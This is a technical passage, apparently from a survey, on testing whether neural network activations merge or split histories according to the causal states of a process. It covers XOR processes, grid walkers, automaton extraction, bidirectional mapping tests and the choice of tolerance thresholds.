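As the first part grows, the vectors for contexts with the same set of possible next tokens increasingly point in the same direction, but only within one subspace. The probabilities of those tokens are represented in an orthogonal subspace, where contexts with different probabilities remain distinct.

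In the simple nonunifilar source, for example, both symbols are always possible once at least one 1 has followed the last 0. After one, two and three 1s, the log odds of a 0 against a 1 are −1.10, −0.69 and −0.51. The theory predicts that the activations for these histories will converge in direction but still differ enough to produce the three values. A test based on cosine similarity could wrongly report that the network merges these histories, even though the network's output depends on the differences between their activations.

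The merging is worse for S, S0 and S1 because they have the same next-symbol probabilities as well as the same possible next symbols. Once the token vectors are fixed, the penalised loss has a single best vector for each combination of a history's next-symbol probabilities and its frequency in the data. Equally common histories from the three states therefore get identical vectors and are wrongly merged.

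Zhao and colleagues checked the theory on a four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories, with 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained it until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its lower bound, and contexts with the same possible next tokens did align. The theory doesn't cover earlier layers, and it assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, while large language models usually have fewer.

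A result for the last layer may also depend on when training stopped. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained transformers to assign 800 inputs to eight combinations of colour and shape. Early in training, the last layer placed inputs with a shared colour or shape near each other. With enough capacity and training, it moved towards grouping them by output label alone, while the layers before it could keep the earlier arrangement. The task required only one prediction per input, so none of this was a wrong merge.

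### The XOR process in a trained transformer

Shai and colleagues tested a trained transformer on the unmarked XOR process. Many of the process's 36 belief states share next-symbol probabilities with other belief states. For example, an observer who has seen nothing and one who has seen a single 0 both expect a 1 with probability 1/2. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the activations of the transformer's four 64-dimensional layers to the belief states, first for each layer separately and then for all four joined into one vector.

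The regression did poorly at the last layer, as expected if that layer merges histories that have the same next-symbol probabilities. It also did poorly at every other single layer, but it recovered the belief states from the joined layers. In the Mess3 process, single layers were enough, including the last. The next-symbol probabilities in Mess3 determine the belief, so the last layer can't merge different beliefs without making the predictions worse.

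The researchers then asked whether the recovered states reflected beliefs or only next-symbol probabilities. They measured the distance between every pair of belief states in the regression's output. These distances matched the true distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and the distances between next-symbol probabilities with an R² of 0.31. The contrast is less informative than it looks, because they had fitted the regression to the beliefs, so its output will have roughly the right distances whenever the fit is good. The 0.31 then mostly describes the process itself, in which beliefs can be far apart and still imply the same next-symbol probabilities.

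Joining the layers also gives the regression at least 256 inputs instead of 64. This process can produce only 1,046 different histories of up to ten symbols. If each counts once, 256 random features would explain about a quarter of the variation in beliefs by chance. That is far too little to account for the close fit, but a held-out score would still be desirable. Shai and colleagues describe held-out and shuffled checks only for Mess3.

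A poor linear fit doesn't prove a merge. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer by Rick Goldstein, who set the weights by hand so that it solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The different-future test depends on whether activations are equal, so the direct check is to measure the distances between them. At each layer, one would take histories with the same length, last symbol and next-symbol probabilities but different beliefs, and see whether their activations are any farther apart than those of histories with the same belief.

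### Three grid positions with the same next step

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) creates the same ambiguity with a walker on a square grid. The walker starts at (0, 0) and must be back there after exactly 20 steps, and all such routes are equally likely. In one version, obstacles block (1, 0), (−1, 0), (3, 0) and (−3, 0). A walker at (0, 0), (2, 0) or (−2, 0) then can't go left or right, and up and down are equally likely. The next-step probabilities are therefore the same at all three positions, but the futures differ. The walker can get back to the start in two steps from (0, 0), but needs at least four from (2, 0).

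The study trained 36 small transformers on three versions of the walk and used linear regression to read the walker's position and the time from their activations. In the version with obstacles, the held-out R² was between 0.84 and 0.97 after the first attention step, but fell to between 0.08 and 0.75 after the next feedforward step. Near the output, the next-step probabilities were almost perfectly readable.

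The first attention step averages the vectors of all moves so far, with nearly equal weights. Left and right have opposite vectors, as do up and down, so the average encodes the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. The same mechanism appeared in all three versions of the walk. The network may therefore separate the three positions as a by-product of this simple averaging, rather than because training pushed it to distinguish their futures.

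The R² values cover all positions and times together, and the study doesn't report distances between the three critical positions. The good fit to a linear code for displacement after attention makes it unlikely that the three positions coincide there. The low values after the feedforward step are harder to interpret, because a network that distorts the map nonlinearly without merging any positions would also produce low values.

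The study also trained 60 recurrent networks. Most came close to the best possible loss, though the smallest ones fell short in the version with obstacles. Position and time could also be read from their hidden states, but explained only 48% to 79% of the variation, compared with 86% to 99% for the transformers after attention. The next-step probabilities explained about 91% of the variation in the top hidden layer in the version with one endpoint and no obstacles, but only 13% with obstacles. A recurrent network needs more than these probabilities in both versions, because even without obstacles, a walker at (0, 0) has the same next-step probabilities at different times, although its future depends on how many steps remain. With obstacles, different positions can also share those probabilities at the same time, which may account for part of the drop. A more curved relationship between the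 probabilities and the hidden state would also lower the percentage explained.

### Wrong merges in a model's output

Researchers can also look for wrong merges without using activations. Vafa and colleagues (2024) take two states of a deterministic automaton and list the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above a threshold, here 0.01. Distinction recall is the share of the listed continuations that the model accepts after a history in the first state and rejects after a history in the second. Distinction precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. For two histories in the same state, compression precision is 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both and 0 otherwise.

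One study trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Intersection read correctly from last layer | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
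| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest paths missed 80% of the continuations that distinguish two states, although its top choice of next turn was almost always legal. A model trained on random walks had near-perfect distinction scores. Training data had a similar effect in the board game Othello, where recall was 1.00 for a model trained on randomly generated games and 0.27 for one trained on championship games.

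Recall can be low even when the activations haven't merged. In the shortest-path model, a linear classifier could read the current intersection from the last layer 91% of the time. Most intersections must therefore have different activations, even though the model's later output often doesn't reflect the difference. Some of the gap may come from the choice of histories, because the metrics use random routes to each state, which can look very different from shortest paths.

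High recall is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show which activations encode the distinction. If a model assigns different probabilities to the same continuation of two histories, something it carries forward must differ. In a recurrent network this is the hidden state, while in a transformer it is the whole set of activations at earlier positions, which nearly always differ because the symbols do. The final-layer activation at the current position is guaranteed to differ only if the next-token probabilities do.

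### How models group states in new tasks

In the 2025 method of Vafa and colleagues, called the inductive bias probe, the researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled histories. They do this 100 times with new labels and compare the predictions for other histories. If m_D(u) is the prediction for history u after fine-tuning on dataset D, and c(u) is the state, then

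R-IB = E[1(m_D(u) = m_D(v)) | c(u) = c(v)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m_D(u) = m_D(v)) | c(u) ≠ c(v)]

Here 1(·) equals 1 if the predictions agree and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of histories. R-IB measures whether the model's predictions agree for histories in the same state, and D-IB measures whether the model distinguishes histories in different states. Because the labels are random, even a perfect model's predictions for two different states would agree half the time. The researchers therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

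One of their tests uses a line of five positions. At each step, a walker moves left, moves right or stays, choosing each legal option with equal probability. The five positions are the causal states, but the three inner ones have the same next-token probabilities. The last two columns of the table split D-IB by whether the two states allow the same next moves.

| Network | R-IB | D-IB without pretraining | D-IB | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
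|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The transformer has the lowest R-IB and D-IB. The other four networks, including the state-space models Mamba and Mamba-2, all pass a state of fixed size from step to step. The ranking is consistent with the idea that this bottleneck encourages a network to track the position. In Othello, pretraining on next moves lowered D-IB in all five architectures. The transformer's score fell from 0.84 to 0.62, so pretraining made it more likely to treat different boards alike.

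Every network was also worse at distinguishing states that allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models group states by their legal next tokens. On the five-position line, distance could also explain this result. The inner positions, which all allow the same moves, are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that encoded the position faithfully along a line, and gave nearby positions similar labels, would also distinguish the inner positions less well. The evidence from Othello is more specific. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. However, similar boards tend to allow similar moves, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

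The probe is weak evidence of whether activations are equal. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with only 100 examples it tends to pick up the most prominent distinctions. In Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.36 after fine-tuning on 10 examples and 0.85 after 500. The information needed to separate the boards was therefore available to the model, but the model used it only after fine-tuning on enough examples.

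### Why the two lines of evidence seem to conflict

Shai and colleagues and the grid-walker study found that networks keep information about the future that isn't needed to predict the next symbol. Both studies by Vafa and colleagues found models that treat different states alike. These results are compatible because a regression can pick out a distinction that has little influence on the output or on what a model learns from a few new examples. The taxi model trained on shortest paths shows both results, with 91% of intersections readable but a distinction recall of 0.20.

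A merge also raises the loss more in some tasks than in others. In the XOR process, losing the first bit of a block adds a third of a bit per symbol to the loss, and the network sees every possible history many times. On a map with thousands of intersections, many mistakes affect only routes that rarely occur in training, so a model can make them and still have a very low loss. Wrong merges are probably more common in tasks like the map, but none of these studies directly compares the activations of such pairs of histories. Both theory and the transformer experiments suggest that the last layer is the most likely to merge histories by their next-token probabilities, so testing only that layer could understate how well the network's activations match the causal states.

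### How future inputs change the causal states

Whether a merge is wrong also depends on what can happen next. Suppose someone adds a switch to the marked XOR process and sets it after the second bit of each block. In one position, the third bit is the XOR as before, and in the other it repeats the first bit. The histories 00 and 11, which shared the causal state T0, now have different futures because their third bits differ when the switch is set to repeat the first bit. The same is true of 01 and 10, so the process has seven causal states instead of five. A network with the original five groups would now make wrong merges, while the seven-group network that keeps both bits, which was a refinement of the original states, would match the new ones exactly.

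*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) defines two histories as belonging to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible sequence of future inputs. Allowing more inputs adds conditions, so it can split causal states but never merge them.

They tested the idea on transformers that predict what an observer sees as two discs move across a flat scene. Normally the observer stays in one place. In the modified version, the viewpoint changes from frame to frame, and the model has to form its internal state before it receives the next viewpoint, so that state has to work for every possible view.

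The researchers changed this state along directions found with probes for the discs' positions, and checked whether the next predicted frame changed as if a disc had really moved. Their score runs from −1, where the prediction still matches the original scene, to +1, where it matches the edited one. With eight-pixel frames, changing viewpoints raised the score from 0.21 to 0.55 for one editing method and from −0.07 to 0.42 for another. This is indirect evidence of a finer partition, because the experiment measured how well edits worked and didn't compare the activations of different histories. The gain disappeared when the step that produces the frame could reread the whole history, since the internal state no longer had to contain everything a new viewpoint might reveal.

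## When a network separates histories with identical futures

A network can also fail to match the causal states by giving different activations to histories with the same future. If this is the only mismatch, the activation partition is a refinement of the causal states, as in the seven-group network for the XOR process. Refinements are common in recurrent networks, and they are practically unavoidable in transformers if two histories are grouped together only when their activations are exactly equal.

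### Where the extra distinctions come from

A transformer first turns each symbol into a vector, often adding another vector for its position, and each layer then adds its output to that vector. The latest symbol and the position therefore stay in the activation unless some layer cancels them. State S of the XOR process includes histories that end in 0 and in 1, and histories of length 3, 6 and 9, so a network could easily split them into many groups. A recurrent network rewrites its hidden vector at every step, but traces of older symbols can survive many updates. These traces may be why k-means usually needed several clusters per state in the large study by Muškardin and colleagues.

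Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) give an example with a coin of unknown bias in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. The best forecast depends only on the number of heads and tails so far, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads should lead to the same state. A recurrent network may still give them different hidden vectors, because training has no explicit incentive to make them equal. The difference probably exists before training, because large untrained recurrent networks tend to send every input history along its own path, which Mikulik and colleagues call a "reservoir effect". Training therefore has to remove distinctions, as well as create them, for the hidden vectors to match the causal states.

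*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer language model almost surely gives different histories different final-layer activations. For any two histories, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, which is a very strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights separate the two histories, so the distance is not zero everywhere, and random starting weights have probability zero of giving both histories the same activation. A step of gradient descent can't map a region with volume into a set with none, so the result still holds after any finite number of steps.

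The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no pair with identical activations. The closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 apart in the last layer. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU units.

If "the same activation" means exact equality, such a transformer passes the different-future test and fails the same-future test regardless of what it has learned. This is consistent with the theory that the last layer merges histories with the same next-symbol probabilities, because long training can bring two vectors ever closer but almost never makes them equal after a finite number of steps. Both tests therefore need a tolerance to be informative about a transformer.

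### Why a refinement still predicts perfectly

Each group in a refinement lies within a single causal state and so gives that state's forecast, which makes the refinement sufficient for prediction, though not minimal. This holds only for the histories in the partition. A network that has memorised a separate activation and output for every training sequence has a refinement of those sequences, but it may fail on longer ones. A network with a few redundant groups may be correct at any length. A small experiment on recurrent networks produced both kinds of network.

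### The streaming parity task

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to report whether a sequence of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The correct output is 0 for even and 1 for odd. Histories fall into two classes, the deterministic counterpart of causal states, because only the parity so far affects later outputs. The main network had one layer of 100 ReLU units and trained on all sequences of up to ten bits, without regularisation. It went on to give correct answers for sequences of up to 10,000 bits.

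The researchers turned the network into an automaton at each stage of training. Every hidden vector became a state, and two vectors counted as the same state if they were closer than 1% of the activations' standard deviation. At first there were few states, because the starting weights were small and all the vectors lay close together. The automaton then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training sequence. Once the training loss reached zero, states merged until every transition led back to an existing state. At that point the error fell suddenly for sequences of every length.

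The researchers counted two vectors as one if they were within a fixed distance of each other, so the same pattern could have appeared if all the vectors had moved closer together. They ruled this out by showing that the average distance between vectors never fell during training.

### When two histories merge

Two vectors in a 100-dimensional space are unlikely to coincide by chance. To explain how training can merge them, van Rossem and Saxe consider two nearby vectors that should produce the same output, one of which the network already gets right. Moving the other vector toward that one also moves its output toward the correct output, because the output changes continuously with the vector. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss by pulling the two together.

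Their model treats the two hidden vectors, h₁ and h₂, as free to move. It also has N free output maps, one for each continuation that follows both histories in the training data, and approximates each map by a straight line near the two vectors. Write d for the distance between the vectors, d₀ for its starting value, and r for the average squared difference between the two histories' starting outputs. Gradient descent on the squared error then leads to a final distance of

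d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B)

with

A = d₀² − N(τ_y/τ_h) r/d₀²

B = N(τ_y/τ_h) × (average squared difference between the correct outputs)

The constants τ_h and τ_y are larger when the vectors and the output maps, respectively, learn more slowly. If the correct outputs differ after at least one shared continuation, B is positive and the vectors stay apart. If the outputs always agree, B is zero and d² ends at A or zero, whichever is larger, so the vectors merge only when A is negative.

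The error for a pair that should have the same outputs disappears when either the vectors meet or the output maps become flat between them, so that the remaining distance has no effect. A positive A means that the maps flatten before the vectors meet. The model therefore needs no special mechanism to account for harmless distinctions, which are the distance left between the vectors when the error reaches zero.

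To see which pairs merge, let G be the average factor by which one update shrinks the distance between two vectors at the start of training, with G below 1. The starting distance is then smaller for longer histories, and the condition for merging becomes roughly

C < N × G^(n − m)

Here m is the length of the shorter history, n is the length of the shortest shared continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. The network therefore merges two histories only if they agree on every shared continuation, they are long enough, there is enough training data, and the starting weights are small enough.

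Experiments matched these predictions. When the researchers varied the size of the training set and the scale of the starting weights, accuracy on sequences of 100 bits jumped sharply from 50% to 100%. All the networks fitted their training data, but those with 50% accuracy had learned the full tree, while those with 100% had learned a finite automaton.

The basic model can't explain why the tree appears first, since its pairs with identical futures only move closer together. In a second version, the two vectors can learn at different speeds, so they can move apart while heading in the same direction, before they merge. Longer sequences should move faster because they pass through the same weights more times. As expected, pairs with very different lengths were more likely to move apart before merging.

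This is a local theory. It ignores that all the vectors and maps depend on the same weights, and it leaves out noise and regularisation. Similar behaviour also occurred with tanh units and on randomly generated automata of up to seven states, so the effect isn't specific to parity.

### What the merged pairs show

All 103,460 pairs of histories that the network merged agreed on every possible future output. Fitting the training data almost guarantees this agreement, because two histories with different parity need different outputs immediately, so merging them would have caused errors. The agreement is therefore not strong evidence that the network learned which histories are equivalent. It is more informative that so many pairs merged at all, since the full tree would have fitted the data equally well.

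The condition also covers only shared continuations that appear in the training data. Two ten-bit histories share only the empty continuation, so they meet the condition if they have the same current output. This is enough for parity, but in a task where two states have the same current output and differ later, the condition could permit wrong merges near the maximum training length.

Many pairs of histories with identical futures never merged. If the count comes from one network and its 2,046 training sequences, only about 10% of the pairs with equal parity merged. Short histories rarely merged, as the condition predicts. Some long ones also stayed apart, perhaps because their vectors never came close enough during training. The final automaton therefore had far more than two states and failed the same-future test, although the network was correct on sequences a thousand times longer than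 any it had trained on.

The number of groups can help to distinguish this kind of refinement from memorisation. As the histories get longer, the number of groups levels off for a finite automaton but doubles with each extra bit for a full tree. A test at only one length could miss this difference.

van Rossem and Saxe also looked for merging in a one-layer transformer trained to subtract numbers modulo 96. The number of distinct attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, rose and then fell, as the number of states had in the recurrent network. The hidden layer showed no such merging. Two inputs can have the same attention pattern and still pass on different content, so the first result doesn't imply that the activations merged. It is also fragile. The researchers set the merging distance at 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training, and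 much larger or smaller values made everything count as one state or every input as its own.

### Merging groups that behave alike

Extra states do little harm if one can identify and combine them afterwards. Van Rossem and Saxe used Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for finding the smallest automaton that behaves the same as a given one. It groups states by output, then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol, until no more splits are needed. For parity, it reduced the learned automaton to two states, one for even and one for odd.

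The same procedure works on the seven-group network for the XOR process. It separates S, S0 and S1 by where they lead, as it did when building the reference partition. The groups 00 and 11 both lead to S and stay together, as do 01 and 10, which leaves the five causal states.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extract an automaton from a recurrent network using its activations as well as its behaviour. They build a tree with one state for every prefix of a sample of strings, and label each state by whether the network accepts that prefix. They then merge two states if their labels agree and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is a small number. Finally, they use Hopcroft's algorithm to remove any remaining redundant states.

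The tree-based method was tested on the seven Tomita languages, with each tree built from 300 strings. It found the correct automaton for the first six languages in all five runs, and for the seventh in three of five. On the seventh, its automata averaged 99.6% accuracy, while k-means with 20 clusters produced an automaton with 57% accuracy.

Changing κ showed that it is safer to start with too many groups than too few. For the language made of repeated "ab", κ = 0.5 merged so much that the automaton accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to the correct two states. Minimisation can combine states that behave alike, but it can't recover a distinction that an earlier step has erased.

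The number of states before minimisation also tended to fall for six of the seven languages as training continued after accuracy had reached 100%. For one language, the researchers needed far fewer strings to extract the correct automaton after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) than after two. A network can therefore lose unnecessary distinctions without visibly changing its decisions, so the result of a same-future test may depend on when training stopped.

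*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar method, but gives each pair of states a dissimilarity score from 0 to 2. The score is 2 if only one of the two states is accepting. The method merges pairs until none scores below a chosen limit.

Minimisation removes the distinctions that the same-future test is meant to detect, which is a serious drawback when testing activations. Any finite automaton that behaves correctly on every string reduces to the same minimal one, so a match after minimisation shows that the groups and their transitions contain enough information, but not that the network treats equivalent histories alike. Reporting the number of groups before and after minimisation keeps these two findings separate.

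### Averaging and projecting before the test

Another option is to represent each state by the average of its activations. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) does this for recurrent models that have several hidden vectors for one state. Suppose a sequence of inputs leads back to the same state but moves the individual vectors. If the update is affine (a linear map plus a constant) and preserves the distribution of these vectors, it also preserves their average.

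But two different states can have the same average activation. For example, a network might store the two bits of an XOR block as coordinates, with −1 for 0 and +1 for 1. Its activations for T0 would be (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and for T1 they would be (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), although the network separates the two states perfectly.

A projection keeps only some directions of the activation space. If the causal state lies in one set of directions and the latest symbol and position lie in another, projecting onto the first set removes the extra distinctions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, used linear regression to find such directions. They trained a transformer on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. The regression recovered the geometry of beliefs for each process. About ten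 dimensions, the number needed to track the five beliefs separately, contained 95% of the variation in the activations.

Shai and colleagues argue that the network represents the beliefs in a form from which a linear map can recover them. This is stronger than claiming that some function can recover them. A transformer's exact activations nearly always identify the entire history, so a sufficiently flexible function could compute the beliefs from the activations even if the network never computed them.

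A projection can't separate two activations that were equal, so if histories with different futures remain apart after projecting, the network must have kept them apart. But a projection can merge activations that differ, so fitting one to the state labels can create the match that the same-future test is supposed to detect. The marked XOR process has only 51 different histories of up to six symbols, counting the bare start marker. In a layer of 64 units, 51 activation vectors will normally be linearly independent, so a linear map can send each one to any target. Such a map could sort even random activations perfectly into the five causal states, and it could fit shuffled labels just as well.

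Fitting the projection on some histories and testing it on others rules out this trivial success. A good result on the test histories still shows only that the causal state is available in some directions, not that the network ignores the others. Mikulik and colleagues chose the directions without labels, keeping as many of the largest principal components of the hidden vectors as the ideal state had dimensions. This avoids fitting the projection to the known states, but it can discard a real difference between states if that difference lies in a direction with little variance.

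### Mapping in both directions

Mikulik and colleagues adapted a test from computer science that shows which of two machines makes the extra distinctions. One machine simulates another if a function maps every state of the second to a state of the first so that the transitions correspond and the outputs agree. If each machine can simulate the other, they are equivalent.

A function from activations to causal states exists only if no activation belongs to two causal states, which the different-future test checks. A function from causal states to activations exists only if each causal state has a single activation, which the same-future test checks. A refinement passes the different-future test but fails the same-future test because it has more than one activation for at least one causal state.

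Researchers fit a function in each direction and measure the error. In the direction from causal states to activations, the best guess for each state is its average activation, so the smallest possible error is the variance of the activations within states. The next table gives this minimum for the marked XOR process, as a share of the target's total variance. Each group has its own activation, the activations are all equally far apart, and a vector with a single 1 represents each causal state.

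| Activation partition | Error from network to causal states | Error from causal states to network |
|---|---|---|
| Causal states | 0% | 0% |
| Next-token partition | 54% | 0% |
| Both bits kept until the XOR | 0% | 21% |
| Causal state and previous block | 0% | 79% |
| Position and latest symbol | 21% | 40% |

The two columns distinguish wrong merges from unnecessary splits, which a blended score does not. But the size of the error for unnecessary splits depends on how the network arranges information in its activations. If the 20-group network stores the previous block in separate directions, at 30% of the scale it uses for the causal state, this error drops from 79% to 8%.

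Mikulik and colleagues applied the test to recurrent networks trained on 14 prediction and gambling tasks. The networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents, and a fitted function could translate their states into the ideal ones with little error. Translating ideal states into network states often produced noticeably different outputs. The researchers think this is because the networks had kept unnecessary distinctions. The XOR example shows how this can happen, since a network that works correctly from either (−1, −1) or (1, 1) may fail when both are replaced with their average, (0, 0).

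*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning, which practise on many related tasks so that they learn to adapt to a new one from memory. Each agent had a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a much smaller bottleneck layer. One type of agent learned only from rewards. In the other, the recurrent and bottleneck layers learned by predicting the next observation and reward.

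The researchers fitted a small neural network to translate states in each direction and tested it on new runs. They measured the error in the translated states and the change in the agent's total reward when it acted on them. The following table lists the state errors, multiplied by 100, for two tasks. In the two-armed bandit, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown odds. In the oracle bandit, one option gives little reward but reveals which of ten others is best.

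| Task | Layer | Training | Network to ideal | Ideal to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | recurrent | reward only | 1.19 | 11.43 |
| Two-armed bandit | recurrent | with prediction | 0.71 | 21.37 |
| Two-armed bandit | bottleneck | reward only | 5.41 | 5.38 |
| Two-armed bandit | bottleneck | with prediction | 1.77 | 0.81 |
| Oracle bandit | recurrent | reward only | 0.51 | 53.72 |
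| Oracle bandit | recurrent | with prediction | 0.14 | 39.33 |
| Oracle bandit | bottleneck | reward only | 6.45 | 51.29 |
| Oracle bandit | bottleneck | with prediction | 0.08 | 2.33 |

The recurrent layers showed the pattern of a refinement: the error was small when mapping from their activations to the ideal states and large when mapping back. Predictive training didn't remove this pattern, and in the two-armed bandit the error in mapping back was even larger. Only the predictive agent's bottleneck had low errors in both directions. The reward-only agent's bottleneck did much worse, so a small layer isn't enough by itself.

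The benefit seems to come mostly from the prediction task, although the predictive agents also had a penalty on how far each new belief could move from the previous one, which might discourage extra distinctions. Removing the penalty raised the bottleneck's ideal-to-network error only from 0.81 to 1.02 in the two-armed bandit, and lowered it in a version where the odds change over time.

These errors depend on the scale of the target vectors, so a larger error in one column doesn't prove that the mismatch is worse. Dividing each error by the variance of its target, as in the XOR table, makes the errors easier to compare. A low error from ideal to network also doesn't prove that the activations match the causal states, because a layer with the same activation for every history would have an error of zero.

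Kuo and colleagues also warn that untrained recurrent layers could already have a low error from network to ideal, because they give each history its own vector and a flexible function can map those vectors to almost anything. The error from ideal to network doesn't have this weakness, because even a flexible function has only one output for each ideal state, so it can't reproduce differences between the activations that belong to that state.

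## Choosing tolerance thresholds

A transformer gives practically every history its own activation vector, and even the same history can produce slightly different vectors on two runs, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Both tests therefore need a tolerance, a distance below which two activations count as the same. The result often depends on the tolerance, so researchers need to justify their choice.

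### Two tolerances

One tolerance, ε_a, applies to activations and determines the activation partition. The other, ε_f, applies to distributions over futures and determines the reference partition.

If the researcher knows the generator, and its causal states are far apart, the choice of ε_f hardly matters. In the marked XOR process, histories in the same state have identical distributions over the next two symbols, while the distributions for histories in different states are at a total variation distance of 1/2 or 1, so any ε_f below 1/2 gives the same five groups. The choice matters more when states lie close together or when the distributions are estimated from data. *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* (2025) uses a typical procedure for data. The procedure counts how often each symbol follows each history, discards histories with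 too few observations, and sums the absolute differences between two histories' next-symbol probabilities. If the sum is within the tolerance, it assigns the two histories to the same causal state.

Setting ε_f to zero would not avoid the problem when the probabilities are estimates. *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2011) discusses this for bisimulation, a relation from computer science that links two states only if they behave identically. Under this rule, two processes whose probabilities differ by a tiny amount are considered as different as two that behave completely differently.

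### Why closeness does not define groups

Being within a tolerance ε is not transitive, unlike exact equality. Suppose the activations for histories u, v and w lie on a line, with v between u and w and 0.08 from each, so that u and w are 0.16 apart. With ε = 0.1, u matches v and v matches w, but u does not match w, so no partition of the histories can satisfy all three conditions.

Single linkage resolves this by grouping any two activations connected by a chain of short steps, so u, v and w end up together. Longer chains can group activations that are much farther apart. For example, fourteen activations spaced 0.08 apart in a line form one group whose ends are 1.04 apart, more than ten times the tolerance. DBSCAN can build chains in the same way.

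Chaining can also distort the reference partition. In the simple nonunifilar source, each further 1 raises the probability that the next symbol is 0, but after the first 1 each increase is smaller than 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.1, chaining therefore merges all histories that end in a 1, even though their probabilities range from 0.25 to almost 0.5.

*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives the general rule that tolerances add up in approximate bisimulation. If s is within ε₁ of t, and t is within ε₂ of u, then s is within ε₁ + ε₂ of u, so a chain of k steps, each within ε, guarantees only that its ends are within kε of each other. *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (2025) defines the distance between two states as the smallest tolerance that relates them. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so problems arise only when it is used to sort states into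 groups.

Complete linkage and fixed centres both keep any two activations in a group at most ε apart. Complete linkage joins two groups only if every activation in one is within ε of every activation in the other. With fixed centres, each activation must lie within ε/2 of its group's centre.

These methods still have to place boundaries between groups, and v could go with either u or w. For the simple nonunifilar source, filling groups of width 0.1 from the lowest probability upwards groups histories by whether they have 0, 1–2, 3–19 or at least 20 ones since the last 0. Filling them from the highest probability downwards gives 0, 1, 2–3 and at least 4.

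Merrill and Tsilivis note that the result of their state-merging method can also depend on the order of the merges, because a merged state keeps only one of the two original vectors. They expect the order not to matter if the threshold is strict enough that merged vectors are nearly equal. The simplest approach for the same-future and different-future tests is to judge each pair by its own distance and form groups only when a clustering score requires them.

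### Four ways to set the activation tolerance

**The noise floor.** The tolerance should be larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same history. Rounding changes a 32-bit number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, but by as much as 0.4% in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. These errors can grow from layer to layer, so it is better to measure their effect than to calculate it. One can run the same histories several times in batches of different sizes and take a high percentile of the distances between repeats, such as the 99th, as the noise floor. If the network has noise in its units, the noise should stay on during these runs.

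The noise floor is only a lower limit on the tolerance. A network that gives exactly the same activations on every run has a noise floor of zero, and a tolerance of zero would put almost every history in its own group.

If every same-state pair is closer than every different-state pair, any ε_a in the gap between the two ranges of distances reproduces the reference partition. If the ranges overlap, no single threshold passes both tests. Finding the gap requires the state labels, so the researcher should choose ε_a using some of the histories and run the tests on the rest.

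Without using labels, Merrill and Tsilivis derive a minimum distance between activations with different patterns in saturated networks, where every unit is close to +1 or −1. When activations are scaled to length 1, two different patterns of d units are at least 2/√d apart. If every activation is within s of its ideal pattern, activations with different patterns are at least 2/√d − 2s apart, so any closer pair must share a pattern.

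The networks had 100 units, and the usual setting, κ = 0.01, corresponds to a distance of about 0.14. The guarantee therefore holds if s is below about 0.03. This rule is cautious, since a much looser κ of 0.4 still gave an almost minimal automaton for the language of repeated "ab".

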